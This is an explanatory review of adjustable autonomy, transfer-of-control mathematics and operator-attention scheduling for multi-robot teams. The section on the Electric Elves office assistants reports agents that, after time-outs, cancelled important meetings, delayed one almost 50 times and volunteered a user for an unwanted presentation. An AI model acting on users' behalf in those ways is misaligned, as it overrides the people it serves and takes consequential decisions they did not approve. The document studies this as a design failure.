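# Adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative planning in multi-robot teams

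## Who may change a robot's independence, and what the terms mean

Adjustable autonomy is any arrangement in which a robot's independence can change while it works. A search drone might follow a person's steering, choose its own search areas for twenty minutes, and then return to direct control. In mixed-initiative planning, a related idea from research on human-computer dialogue, a person and software both contribute to a plan, and either can start a change to it. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the phrase "mixed initiative" to a 1970 teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and its use for human-robot teams to 1997.

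Adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative planning are used together in multi-robot teams because one person cannot steer many robots by hand. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues point out in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* that robots need some autonomy to keep the operator's workload tolerable, and that changing the type of autonomy may help when the workload or the environment changes. Systems differ in who may make that change.

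### One lost vehicle, four arrangements

Suppose one operator supervises four small aircraft searching a hillside, each covering one sector. Aircraft 3 develops a fault and lands with half its sector unsearched. The team now needs replanning, which means revising which vehicle does which task and when.

With operator-initiated delegation, the human assigns goals or tasks, and the machine never starts a change in who decides. If one of four search aircraft abandons its sector, a warning appears on the display, but the other three continue searching their own sectors. The abandoned ground stays unsearched until the operator assigns it to one of them. The operator may give a broad instruction ("finish the north slope") and leave the route to software, so delegation can involve a good deal of automation. But if the operator is busy studying a photograph of what may be a jacket, the plan stays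 as it was.

Operator-set autonomy also lets the human, and only the human, change the robots' level of independence. For example, the operator can switch the three remaining aircraft from "search the assigned sector, then wait" to "choose the next sector yourself". The aircraft then divide up the unsearched half-sector without further instruction. The operator still has to notice the loss and find time to make the switch.

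In a system-set arrangement, only the software changes the level of independence. When it detects the lost aircraft, it switches the other three to the self-assigning mode and re-divides the hillside within seconds. The operator may learn of this from a line of text, and may have information the software lacks, such as a witness's report that the missing walker was on the ridge.

Under mixed initiative, either the human or the machine may propose or make a change to the plan or to who is in control. The planner might offer a new division of the ground for the operator to accept or edit. Aircraft 4 might start on the empty sector by itself, and the operator might call it back. The human and the machine can redirect the same aircraft in the same few seconds, a conflict the other arrangements mostly avoid, so the design needs a rule for which instruction prevails.

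Papers use these terms inconsistently. Many call operator-set autonomy "adaptable" and system-set autonomy "adaptive". Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, also use "adaptive" when the agent alone decides, but they reserve "adjustable autonomy" for exclusive control by the human supervisor. Scerri and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" in nearly the opposite sense, for agents that vary their own autonomy. They are known for transfer-of-control strategies, which are plans for when a robot should pass a decision to a person and when it should take the decision back. Hardin and Goodrich report that mixed initiative outperformed adjustable autonomy in a simulated search, but they were comparing it with supervisor-only control, so the result does not apply directly to agents of Scerri's kind.

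### When is initiative really mixed?

"Mixed initiative" is an even less reliable label. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, apply it to an interface in which the operator calls a named play and software works out the details, which is closer to delegation. Jiang and Arkin define an initiative as an element of the mission, anything from low-level motion control to setting goals, and call it mixed only when each team member has the authority to step in and seize it. This is stricter than the definition above, which requires only a proposal. A planner that draws up a new schedule unasked and then waits for approval meets the looser definition but not the stricter one, because it cannot take control.

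Their taxonomy sorts systems by what the two sides share, when control shifts, and how the handoff works.

To measure how much initiative the human and the robot share, they split a mission into goal setting, planning and execution. The span of mixed initiative is the number of these phases in which both may take the initiative. A system with a span of zero is "disjoint", one is "slightly joint", two is "mostly joint" and three is "significantly joint". If the operator of the search aircraft sets the goals and draws up the plan while the aircraft only execute it, they share no phase and the system is disjoint, however capable the aircraft are. If the aircraft may also redraw the plan, they share planning with the operator and the span is one.

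The timing of a shift in autonomy can be reactive, deliberative or a hybrid of the two. A reactive system shifts when a particular event occurs. For example, if the link to aircraft 3 drops, aircraft 4 takes the sector. A deliberative system first weighs the benefits and drawbacks of a shift, using a model of the operator, the task and the surroundings. It might estimate whether the operator is busy and whether waiting two minutes would do more harm than a poor choice of sector. Reactive systems suit emergencies that leave no time for this calculation, and a hybrid system can use either method.

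Handoffs can rely on explicit coordination, such as a warning before the robot takes over, or on implicit coordination, in which teammates anticipate one another without overt messages. Implicit coordination works only if everyone shares an accurate understanding of the situation and of each other's duties. Adaptive coordination switches between the two as conditions change. Some systems have no coordination, and teammates simply take the initiative.

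Jiang and Arkin then classify sixteen systems whose designers had described them as mixed-initiative, and find that eight are disjoint. One is MAPGEN, the planning tool for the Mars Exploration Rovers, in which the user triggers every planning operation. Another is a search-and-rescue system in which the robot looks for victims, the human drives, and neither takes over the other's job. Five more, including the simulation by Hardin and Goodrich, share a single element and shift control reactively with no coordination. Typically, the robot in these systems may override its driver to avoid an obstacle. Only one design, by Adams and colleagues, shares all three phases. It infers the operator's emotional state from bodily signals and may take over from a person who shows extreme stress or panic.

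The count depends on a strict test and a small sample, but it is still a good reason to check whether the machine in a paper could ever have taken control, rather than rely on the paper's title.

### Levels of automation, consent and exception

The four arrangements concern who may change a robot's independence, whereas levels of automation describe how much independence the machine has at a given moment. The best-known scale has ten levels and goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the version published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and reproduced in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019).

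| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help: the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it |
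| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the human |

Level 5 corresponds to management by consent, in which the machine may act only after a person approves. Level 6 corresponds to management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it. Endsley and Kiris made much the same distinction between "consensual" and "monitored" artificial intelligence in their 1995 scheme, which Gawron also describes.

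Consent and exception differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Under consent, the new division of the hillside waits for approval and the abandoned sector stays empty. Under exception, three aircraft change course when a countdown ends, whether the operator agreed with the plan or never saw it. Consent therefore risks delay, while exception risks carrying out a plan that the operator has not examined. Some evidence also suggests that people handle a failure less well when more of the task has been automated. In the Endsley and Kiris experiment, as Gawron summarises it, the share of correct responses after a failure was highest when people had been working manually and lowest when the system had been fully automatic.

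A single number rarely describes a whole team's autonomy. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four classes of function that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The search software might detect the loss of aircraft 3 by itself, offer a tentative diagnosis, ask for consent to a new plan, and upload the routes automatically. If each of the four aircraft can have its own setting for each function, the team has sixteen settings. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) likewise allows a different level for each task.

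Even on a scale built for one field, a single level can combine different rules about human approval. At Level 3 in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), the ground software can act on its plans for faults and risks without human approval but must submit mission-level plans for approval. Someone who knew only the level number could not tell whether the software needs permission to act on a given plan.

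*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises a deeper objection, that a single scale assumes more automation must mean less human control. The paper puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim high on both. A planner that re-divides the hillside automatically but lets the operator redraw any boundary would score high on both. The paper also reports that Sheridan himself was surprised in 2000 by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. In an exchange about the evidence for such models, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that levels based on theories of human information processing may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems.

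Describing a level of autonomy as a set of permissions is more exact. Hardin and Goodrich define a robot's autonomy as the set of tasks it takes on or receives. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on human cyber-physical systems, defines each level by the actions that the automation may control. It then uses reactive synthesis, which derives a controller from a formal specification, to check whether those actions are enough to meet the objectives safely, given how the human behaves. Describing levels as sets also shows that some cannot be ranked. For example, an aircraft that may choose its sector but not its altitude is neither more nor less autonomous than one with the opposite permissions.

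### Losing track of the automation

Any system whose independence can change has more than one mode, and the operator has to know which one is active. Mode confusion means the operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Automation surprise means the automation does something the operator did not expect.

Mode confusion and surprise often occur together, but either can happen alone. Suppose the operator thinks aircraft 2 is in the "search, then wait" mode when it is choosing its own sectors. The mode confusion begins immediately, but the surprise comes only when the aircraft finishes its sector and flies off. If the mission ends before then, the confusion may never come to light. An operator who knows the correct mode can still be surprised if the aircraft's rule for picking a sector is obscure.

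System-set autonomy and mixed initiative make such errors easier in one respect, because the mode can change without the operator doing anything. Operator-set autonomy only partly prevents them, since people forget mode changes they have made themselves. Jiang and Arkin treat the handoff as a weak point for any team and repeat Bruemmer and colleagues' warning that badly designed shifts of control can lead to lost awareness of the situation, poorer performance and catastrophic failure. Most of the systems in their survey had no coordination during the handoff.

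### How many robots can one person handle?

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, is roughly

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

If each search aircraft can work alone for six minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, fan-out is (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, because the operator can make four two-minute visits in each eight-minute cycle. But with four aircraft, the operator's utilisation, the share of mission time spent on tasks, is 100 per cent, which leaves no time to deal with a lost aircraft. With three aircraft left, utilisation falls to 75 per cent, which frees two minutes in every eight for replanning.

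Hardin and Goodrich explain that autonomy affects fan-out through neglect time, and the operator's interface affects it through interaction time. In the example, raising neglect time to ten minutes gives a fan-out of six, while cutting interaction time to one minute instead gives seven. These figures are optimistic because they assume identical robots that ask for attention in turn, whereas real robots may need help at the same time and have to queue. The harm from queueing depends on whether a waiting robot can keep doing something useful, which Hardin and Goodrich regard as a key determinant of fan-out. In their simulation, one supervisor had 200 searchers.

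Changing a robot's mode also takes time and attention. Under operator-set autonomy, an operator who needs the robots to be more independent must change their modes when attention is scarcest. This is probably the best practical argument for letting the machine start some changes, and the risk of mode confusion is a large part of the argument against.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model such as the fan-out formula shows what follows from its assumptions, which may not hold on a real hillside. A working design shows that engineers can build a scheme and that it handles the cases they tried, but tired people may still be unable to use it.

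Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of who may change a robot's level of autonomy, because the experimenter can vary that alone. But the conditions are artificial. Hardin and Goodrich, for example, ran ten-minute trials in a simulator, with 12 participants in one experiment and 18 in the other. Field exercises involve real radios, terrain and breakdowns, but they are expensive, so researchers usually manage few runs and seldom get a clean comparison. Records of daily operation cover far longer periods. Researchers can use them to learn which functions people rely on and which they switch off, but rarely how the same work would have gone under another arrangement.

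Accident reports can reconstruct a handoff almost second by second, including what the operator believed at the time, but they contain little information about how often similar handoffs go well. A Swedish study of industrial accidents involving control systems, which Gawron summarises, has the same limitation. A quarter of the accidents happened while a worker was correcting a deviation, such as freeing stuck material. Recovery from disturbances is therefore worth studying, but nobody can calculate its rate of risk without knowing how many hours workers spent on such corrections.

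## Mathematical models of when a robot should hand over a decision

A robot facing a decision it would make badly can ask a person, but the person may answer late or not at all while the rest of the team waits. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed a mathematical theory of how to balance the risk of a poor decision against the risk of a late one. Their evidence came from Electric Elves, a team of software office assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule a meeting if its user was late, volunteer the user for a presentation and order lunch. Friday faced the same problem as a robot in a team, because other people's plans depended on decisions that its user often understood better than it did.

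### Why a single hand-over failed

The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices by building two decision trees, sets of branching rules derived from recorded examples. One chose an action, and the other determined whether to take it or ask the user. Once Friday had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer. None came, so colleagues arrived at the meeting room and wasted their time.

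The designers then added a time limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday acted alone. This worked better, but round-the-clock use still led to what Scerri and colleagues call dramatic failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
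- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, also after a time-out.

When the software waited indefinitely for an answer, the user's silence harmed the team. With a time limit, the software eventually made the decision itself, although it was no better at making it than before. The same limit also applied to harmless and harmful choices. The repeated delays occurred because Friday looked only one step ahead and never compared fifty short delays with one long one.

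A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of hand-overs and take-backs planned in advance, which can include changes to the team's deadlines to allow more time. In the paper's notation, H gives control to the human, A gives it to the agent and D changes a deadline. H(5)A therefore gives the human five minutes to decide before the agent decides alone, which is the rule that failed in the office. HDHA would ask the human, postpone the deadline if no answer came, ask again, and then let the agent decide. In the hillside search, aircraft 4 could use HDHA to settle whether it should take over the abandoned half-sector, postponing the rendezvous if the human did not answer the first request.

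### The expected utility of a strategy

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the average payoff of each. Without the labels for the particular decision and decision-maker, their formula is

EU(s) = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt, from t = 0 to infinity

- EU(s) is the expected utility of strategy s.
- t is the time since the decision arose.
- P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t by whoever has control at that moment.
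- EQ(t) is the expected quality of that party's decision, which combines the chance of each outcome with its benefit or cost.
- W(t) is the wait cost, the harm to the team from having no decision until time t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a final deadline.

The integral adds up the payoff at each moment the decision could be made, weighted by the probability that it is made then. When control passes from one party to another, P and EQ change.

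A deadline change needs two more quantities: D_value, the amount of time it gains, and D_cost, its price. If the agent makes the change at time Δ, the total cost of reaching a decision at a later time t is

W(Δ) + [W(t − D_value) − W(Δ − D_value)] + D_cost

The team has already paid W(Δ). From then on, the wait cost rises only as fast as it did D_value minutes earlier. (The article's running text reverses two signs in this expression, but its table of equations has them right.)

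### When does taking a decision back pay?

Suppose a human decision is worth 10 and the robot's own is worth 6. Replies arrive at random at a rate of 0.1 a minute, so the average wait is ten minutes, and the chance of a reply in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the robot has already waited. Waiting t minutes reduces the decision's value by 0.02t². These numbers are invented, and the example has no final deadline.

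The two simple options, acting at once and waiting indefinitely for a reply, are both worth 6 to the robot. When replies arrive at random at this rate, the average of t² is 2/0.1² = 200, so subtracting the average delay penalty from the value of 10 gives 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 6 for waiting.

Now let the robot ask, but take the decision back after T minutes. The chance that no reply has come by then is e^(−0.1T), so the expected utility is

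V(T) = ∫ 0.1e^(−0.1t) × (10 − 0.02t²) dt [from 0 to T] + e^(−0.1T) × (6 − 0.02T²)

The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers the take-back. It is easier to work out quality and cost separately:

average quality = 10 − 4e^(−0.1T)

average wait cost = 4 − (4 + 0.4T)e^(−0.1T)

V(T) = 6 + 0.4T × e^(−0.1T)

At T = 10, V(T) is 6 + 4/e, or about 7.5, which is better than either simple option. This is the maximum, because the slope of V(T), 0.4e^(−0.1T) × (1 − 0.1T), is zero at ten minutes. The exact timing matters little, since taking the decision back after 5 minutes gives 7.2 and after 20 minutes gives 7.1.

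The ten-minute limit is the point where the penalty for waiting another minute equals the expected gain. Each extra minute brings a chance of about 0.1 of gaining 4 points, an expected gain of 0.4. The penalty for that minute is about 0.04t, where t is the number of minutes already waited, so it rises from almost nothing to 0.4 after ten minutes.

With a linear cost of c points a minute, this crossing never happens. The average wait until a reply or a take-back is 10 × (1 − e^(−0.1T)) minutes, so

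V(T) = 10 − 4e^(−0.1T) − 10c × (1 − e^(−0.1T))

= e^(−0.1T) × 6 + (1 − e^(−0.1T)) × (10 − 10c)

Acting at once is worth 6, and waiting indefinitely is worth 10 − 10c. V(T) is a weighted average of the two, so it can never exceed the better one. When c is 0.2 points a minute, waiting indefinitely yields 8 and taking the decision back after ten minutes yields 7.3. When c is 0.5, waiting indefinitely yields 5, taking the decision back after ten minutes yields 5.4, and acting at once yields 6. After ten minutes of silence, the robot has the same chance of a reply and loses the same number of points per minute as when it began, so if asking was worthwhile then, it still is.

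Scerri and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person if the chance of a reply stays constant and the wait cost does not accelerate. Taking the decision back therefore makes sense only if the wait cost accelerates or a reply becomes less likely as the silence continues. Both conditions seem plausible for robots in the field, but a designer should check whether either holds.

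Changing a deadline can help further. If the robot in the quadratic example has no answer after ten minutes, it can give up 0.5 in utility to postpone the deadline by ten minutes and wait up to ten minutes more. This plan raises its expected utility from about 7.5 to 7.8. With a linear cost, the postponement gains nothing because each minute of waiting reduces utility by the same amount before and after it. In the exponential-cost case that Scerri and colleagues plot, deadline changes are worth most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because an unlikely reply will probably not come even with the extra time and a likely one would have come soon anyway.

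A strategy with fewer steps is sometimes better. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with a penalty for waiting that rose exponentially. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. When the penalty rose very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait. When it rose quickly, the best strategy was usually to give that party a brief chance to decide and then act.

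### Choosing a strategy as events unfold

A fixed sequence such as HDHA cannot respond if the user walks out of the office halfway through. Friday therefore used a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. In the basic model, the state records who controls the decision, whether that party has replied, and the time. The agent can transfer control, change the deadline or wait.

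Each step without a reply incurs a penalty equal to the increase in W over that step. A deadline change incurs a penalty of D_cost and moves the clock back by D_value. A reply ends the process and gives a reward equal to the quality of that party's decision. The value iteration algorithm then finds the best action in every state by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that could follow it. The resulting table of best actions gives the best strategy, in which the next step depends on what has happened so far.

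Friday's model for meetings had about 2,800 states per meeting and included the user's location to help estimate when the user would arrive. It could produce a sequence such as asking the user, waiting, and then delaying the meeting by 15 minutes without approval. The model also gave a fourth delay an infinite penalty, which effectively banned it, and users could add their own prohibitions.

When Scerri and colleagues varied the cost of delaying a meeting, Friday chose to ask the user in the most states at intermediate costs, where the choice was close. At low costs, mistakes did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. At very high costs, it could confidently rule out a delay.

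### Seven months in the office

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays on their own. The group also used automated auctions to choose presenters for its research meetings. The software chose the presenter in five of seven auctions, and people chose in the other two in exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

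According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the earlier catastrophic mistakes recurred after the MDP replaced the decision trees. The remaining errors were typically requests for input made a few minutes too early. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

This is good evidence that people could tolerate the system, but weaker evidence that the strategies were the reason. It comes from a before-and-after comparison, not a controlled trial, and the designers were among the users. The new version also changed several things at once, and its ban on a fourth delay would have prevented the run of almost 50 delays under nearly any method of reasoning.

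The auctions provided a small test of whether the MDP was needed. Conditions varied little between auctions, so the theory predicted that one fixed strategy would be enough. The researchers replaced the general MDP code with three lines that waited for human input and then decided, and checked the new rule against logs of three auctions. It would have closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent of the available time left, compared with 25, 14 and 29 per cent under the MDP.

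The link to robots was more tentative. Scerri and colleagues applied their equations to earlier experiments by Goodrich, Olsen and others on robots whose operator neglected them for varying periods. The equations reproduced the general shape of the performance curves, but the researchers already knew the results when they chose how to represent each control scheme. Later, in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (2004), Scerri, Sycara and Tambe put transfer-of-control strategies into software that travels around a team to get human input or make the decision itself. They reported initial results with many uncrewed aircraft and a few people.

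### What RIAACT changed

Friday's model assumed that any reply from the user was correct. This is reasonable when the question is whether the user will attend a meeting, but less so when an operator directs a search from an old map and might send aircraft 4 to a sector that aircraft 2 has just finished. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) addresses the inconsistent decisions that result because people and agents can have very different views of the world. Its method, which the same researchers developed further in 2009, requires the team to plan for resolving the inconsistency instead of treating the human's reply as final.

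Whether a disagreement is worth resolving depends on how late it arises. In the worked example, a two-minute check of a doubtful instruction adds 0.32 to the wait cost if the instruction arrives at minute 3, and 1.28 if it arrives at minute 15. The robot might sensibly query the early instruction, but obey the late one or take the decision back.

RIAACT also plans in continuous time. Friday's model divides time into steps, and an agent that can act only at the end of a step may miss the best moment. With 20-minute steps, the best take-back in the worked example yields 7.1 instead of 7.5. Shorter steps reduce the loss but multiply the states, and Friday had so many states mainly because it divided time finely. Treating time as continuous avoids this trade-off. This matters most in the situations Schurr and colleagues had in mind, where the team has deadlines and nobody knows how long a human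 action will take.

### When the robot's estimates are wrong

Every version of the theory needs estimates of how good the human's decisions are, how quickly the human replies and how much harm delay does. The table shows what happens in the worked example if the robot keeps its ten-minute limit but one of its estimates is wrong.

| True situation | Act at once | Take back after 10 minutes | Wait indefinitely |
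|---|---|---|---|
| As the robot believes | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Human decision is worth 7, not 10 | 6 | 5.6 | 3 |
| Replies take 50 minutes on average, not 10 | 6 | 5.0 | −90 |
| Delay costs four times as much | 6 | 4.3 | −6 |

In each case where an estimate is wrong, the robot would have done better not to ask. But taking the decision back limits the loss, especially when replies are slow. This may be a better argument for transfer-of-control strategies than the 1.5-point gain when every estimate is right.

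Errors of this size in estimated reply times are realistic. Electric Elves users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation but an hour on a handheld device. The random-reply assumption also ignores that a long silence can mean no reply is coming. Suppose each minute of delay loses 0.2 points, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the operator has left and will never answer. A robot that does not allow for this chance will calculate an expected score of 8 and wait indefinitely, so its expected loss grows without limit. The best plan is to take the decision back after about 14 minutes, which gives an expected score of 6.6. Taking a decision back can therefore be worthwhile even when the loss from delay is linear, provided that a long silence makes a reply less likely.

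The penalty for delay is the hardest quantity to justify. Scerri and colleagues chose an exponential curve partly because it kept the mathematics simple, and they note that a polynomial was also possible. When a user was away from the department before a large meeting, the exponential curve gave waiting indefinitely an expected utility of about −2 × 10¹⁷, compared with 14.6 for acting alone. The ranking of the strategies is believable, but the gap is far too large for an office meeting and results from the shape of the curve.

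Scerri and colleagues also tested how much Friday's choices depended on its settings. Small changes around the values in use made little difference, but elsewhere a small change could alter many choices. Their model also treats each decision in isolation, which is a more important limit for robots because, when their requests queue for one operator, the reply times depend on the robots' own strategies.

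### Can a robot learn these quantities?

A robot could make some of the estimates from experience. It can record how long its operator takes to reply, but if it always takes decisions back after ten minutes, it never sees the replies that would have come later, so it cannot tell a slow operator from an absent one. Human decision quality is harder to learn, since the robot needs to see how each decision turned out and judge what would have happened otherwise. The harm from delay depends partly on what the team values, which the robot cannot learn from reply times.

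Reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and reward, can learn when to change the level of autonomy without the separate estimates. The ATA-HRL system uses it to reassign tasks and select the autonomy mode in teams with several people and several robots. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) reports that ATA-HRL outperformed systems with fixed autonomy when mission conditions changed.

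*Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with many decisions at once. The robots learn together how to share out tasks and scarce human attention, and when to communicate, taking into account how old their information is. The researchers tested the method on their own benchmark, with up to 16 robots, 6 humans and 112 tasks. In the large scenario, it beat the strongest alternative on timely mission completion, weighted by task. Someone still had to decide how much delay matters, but did so by setting the task weights in the scoring rule.

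*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* relies on the designer to specify the agent's decision quality, but a robot's competence also changes as it learns. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a scheduler that shares control between a learned skill and two kinds of assistance. As the skill's success rate in a ring-transfer task rose from zero to 88 per cent, the scheduler raised the skill's share of control time from 36 to 91 per cent. The assistance was automated, however, so the scheduler never had to wait for a person who might not answer.

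Other recent work improves the model without learning it. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, add the human's level of attention to the state of an MDP and separate proposing an action from carrying it out. An attentive person may accept or reject a suggestion, while an inattentive one may ignore it, which triggers a fallback. This is more realistic than assuming that every reply settles the decision, but the model assumes that the robot can observe the person's attention directly. In the field, a robot can usually observe only that the person hasn't replied. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists uncertainty about human availability among the problems that transfer-of-control models for today's software agents still have to handle.

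## Models and tests of routing many robots' requests to few operators

When many robots share a few operators, how long a robot waits for an answer depends on what the other robots are asking. In their 2004 work on large teams of uncrewed aircraft, Scerri and colleagues point to two further difficulties: events continue while a decision is pending, and the people and machines involved are spread across the team.

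Their design represents each coordination job as an explicit role instead of leaving it implicit in a communication protocol. In the hillside search, one such role could be finding an aircraft for an empty sector. Software can examine an explicit role and work out whether a person's input would be useful. The travelling software, called a mobile agent, then carries the pending decision around the team under a transfer-of-control strategy, so a slow reply cannot stall the team.

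The initial results, with many aircraft and a few people, are more relevant to whether the mechanism can run at that scale than to whether it routes requests well. If twenty such agents contact the same operator at once, they still form a queue.

### How long does a request take to clear?

In *task switching and single vs multiple alarms*, an analysis of two experiments on scheduling, the operator is the server in a queue and the robots' requests are the jobs. Suppose each of 20 robots asks for help once in ten minutes on average, and an answer takes 20 seconds on average. Requests arrive at two a minute and the operator can answer three a minute, so utilisation is 67 per cent. In the standard model of a single queue, the average time from request to completed answer is

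time to clear = 1 / (answers per minute − requests per minute)

The time to clear a request is then 1 / (3 − 2) = 1 minute, of which 40 seconds is waiting. With 40 per cent more robots, 28 in all, requests arrive at 2.8 a minute, utilisation is 93 per cent and the time to clear rises fivefold to 1 / (3 − 2.8) = 5 minutes.

For the same figures, the fan-out formula gives (10 minutes + 20 seconds) / 20 seconds = 31 robots, so robots in a team within its fan-out can still wait five minutes for each answer. This is compatible with the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2007), where the maximum team size was always at least as large as fan-out. Mau and Dolan therefore call fan-out a lower bound on the maximum team size. Because requests are irregular, the operator is idle at some moments even with 31 robots, so a 32nd robot can still get some help, but every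 robot waits longer.

The queue calculation has three assumptions:

- Robots ask independently of one another.
- Answer times vary at random, with many short answers and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- The pool of robots is so large that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are already waiting.

With only 28 robots, the last assumption makes a big difference. If a robot stops work when it asks, and then works for ten minutes on average after each answer, the robots in the queue cannot add to it. The time to clear is then about 45 seconds with 20 robots and 78 seconds with 28. The queue stays short because robots stop working while they wait, and with 28 robots, about three are standing still at any moment. A robot that carries on with other work while it waits loses less, but it may raise new questions and lengthen the queue. It could also withdraw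 its request and decide for itself, which shortens the queue for the others.

Correlated requests are a more serious problem. If a satellite positioning fault makes all 20 robots ask for help at the same moment, once every ten minutes, the operator is still busy 67 per cent of the time. But the average request now takes 3.5 minutes to clear, and the last takes 6 minutes 40 seconds. Software that detected the common cause could ask the operator one question instead of twenty.

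Adding a second operator cuts the delay sharply, but the size of the cut depends on who receives which requests. If each operator handles 14 of the 28 robots, the average request clears in about 38 seconds. If they share a queue, it clears in about 26 seconds, because neither sits idle while a request waits for the other. This assumes that both operators understand every robot equally well, which may not be true if one of them has been following the robots on the north slope all morning.

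### Should software choose the next robot?

Control rooms use alarms tied to abnormal readings to direct people's attention. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, explain that this is hard for a robot team because an abnormal state of the whole team is difficult to define. But when the robots' tasks are largely independent, each robot can monitor itself and report its own faults.

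Chien and colleagues tested alarms for robot failures in an urban search-and-rescue task. Operators worked with no alarms, with every alarm shown, or with an aid that showed only the top alarm to limit their workload. The area searched and the number of victims found did not differ between the three conditions. But operators who saw every alarm were faster to detect both the failures and the victims entering the robots' camera views, even though no alarm announced the victims.

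The order in which an operator handles requests also affects how long robots wait for help. Suppose three robots need 60, 20 and 10 seconds of one operator's time and ask in that order, almost simultaneously. First-in-first-out clears the requests after 60, 80 and 90 seconds, an average of 77. Shortest-job-first clears them after 10, 30 and 90 seconds, an average of 43. However, the robot with the longest request now waits 30 seconds before the operator starts on it, and could wait much longer if short requests kept arriving.

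In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) compared these two rules with an open queue, which shows all current alarms and lets the operator choose among them. The failures took different amounts of time to fix. In slides on the experiment, Sycara (2016) classes a frozen camera feed as a short fix and a map position that had stopped updating as a long one.

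Operators resolved the most failures, and resolved them fastest, with shortest-job-first and the open queue. Mental workload was lowest with shortest-job-first and first-in-first-out. Chien and colleagues report that operators missed the fewest victims with first-in-first-out, followed by shortest-job-first and then the open queue, whereas Sycara lists first-in-first-out and shortest-job-first together as best. A plausible explanation for the open queue's worse result is that operators had to decide which failure to fix next, which left them less attention for the camera feeds. On either account, shortest-job-first was the safest choice because each of the other queues came last on some measure.

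Guidance on which robot to attend to can fail even when the advice is good. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which the guidance used a demonstrably better strategy for selecting robots, yet performance did not improve. They had earlier suggested that operators did worse because they could not control when to switch between robots. An operator who is working out where a robot is may have to start again after an imposed switch, and a simple queue model leaves out this repeated work. Yao and Zhang also note that scheduling a human operator poorly can make a human-robot system perform worse overall.

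A display that shows one alarm at a time also makes the operator more dependent on the software, because the operator has no list to check against if the software puts the wrong robot first. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) therefore compared shortest-job-first with an open queue when the automation was imperfect.

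Later, in *Attention Allocation for Human Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) studied operators' strategies under different queues and levels of reliability. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of recorded actions, and found fundamental differences between the conditions. They argue that conventional measures, such as the number of targets marked, contain little information about strategy. The choice of queue apparently changes how people work as well as how quickly they fix robots. The states are inferred statistically, though, and may not match what the operators were thinking.

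### Ranking robots by what help would change

Shortest-job-first ignores how much harm each robot's delay causes, and it applies only to robots that have already asked for help. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) ranks robots by the value of helping them now, including those still working normally.

In their model, each robot travels through a series of waypoints and may get stuck at any of them until an operator helps. An operator can help one robot at a time, and may take over a working robot to keep it out of trouble. Unlike the jobs in an ordinary queue, many robots finish without needing an operator.

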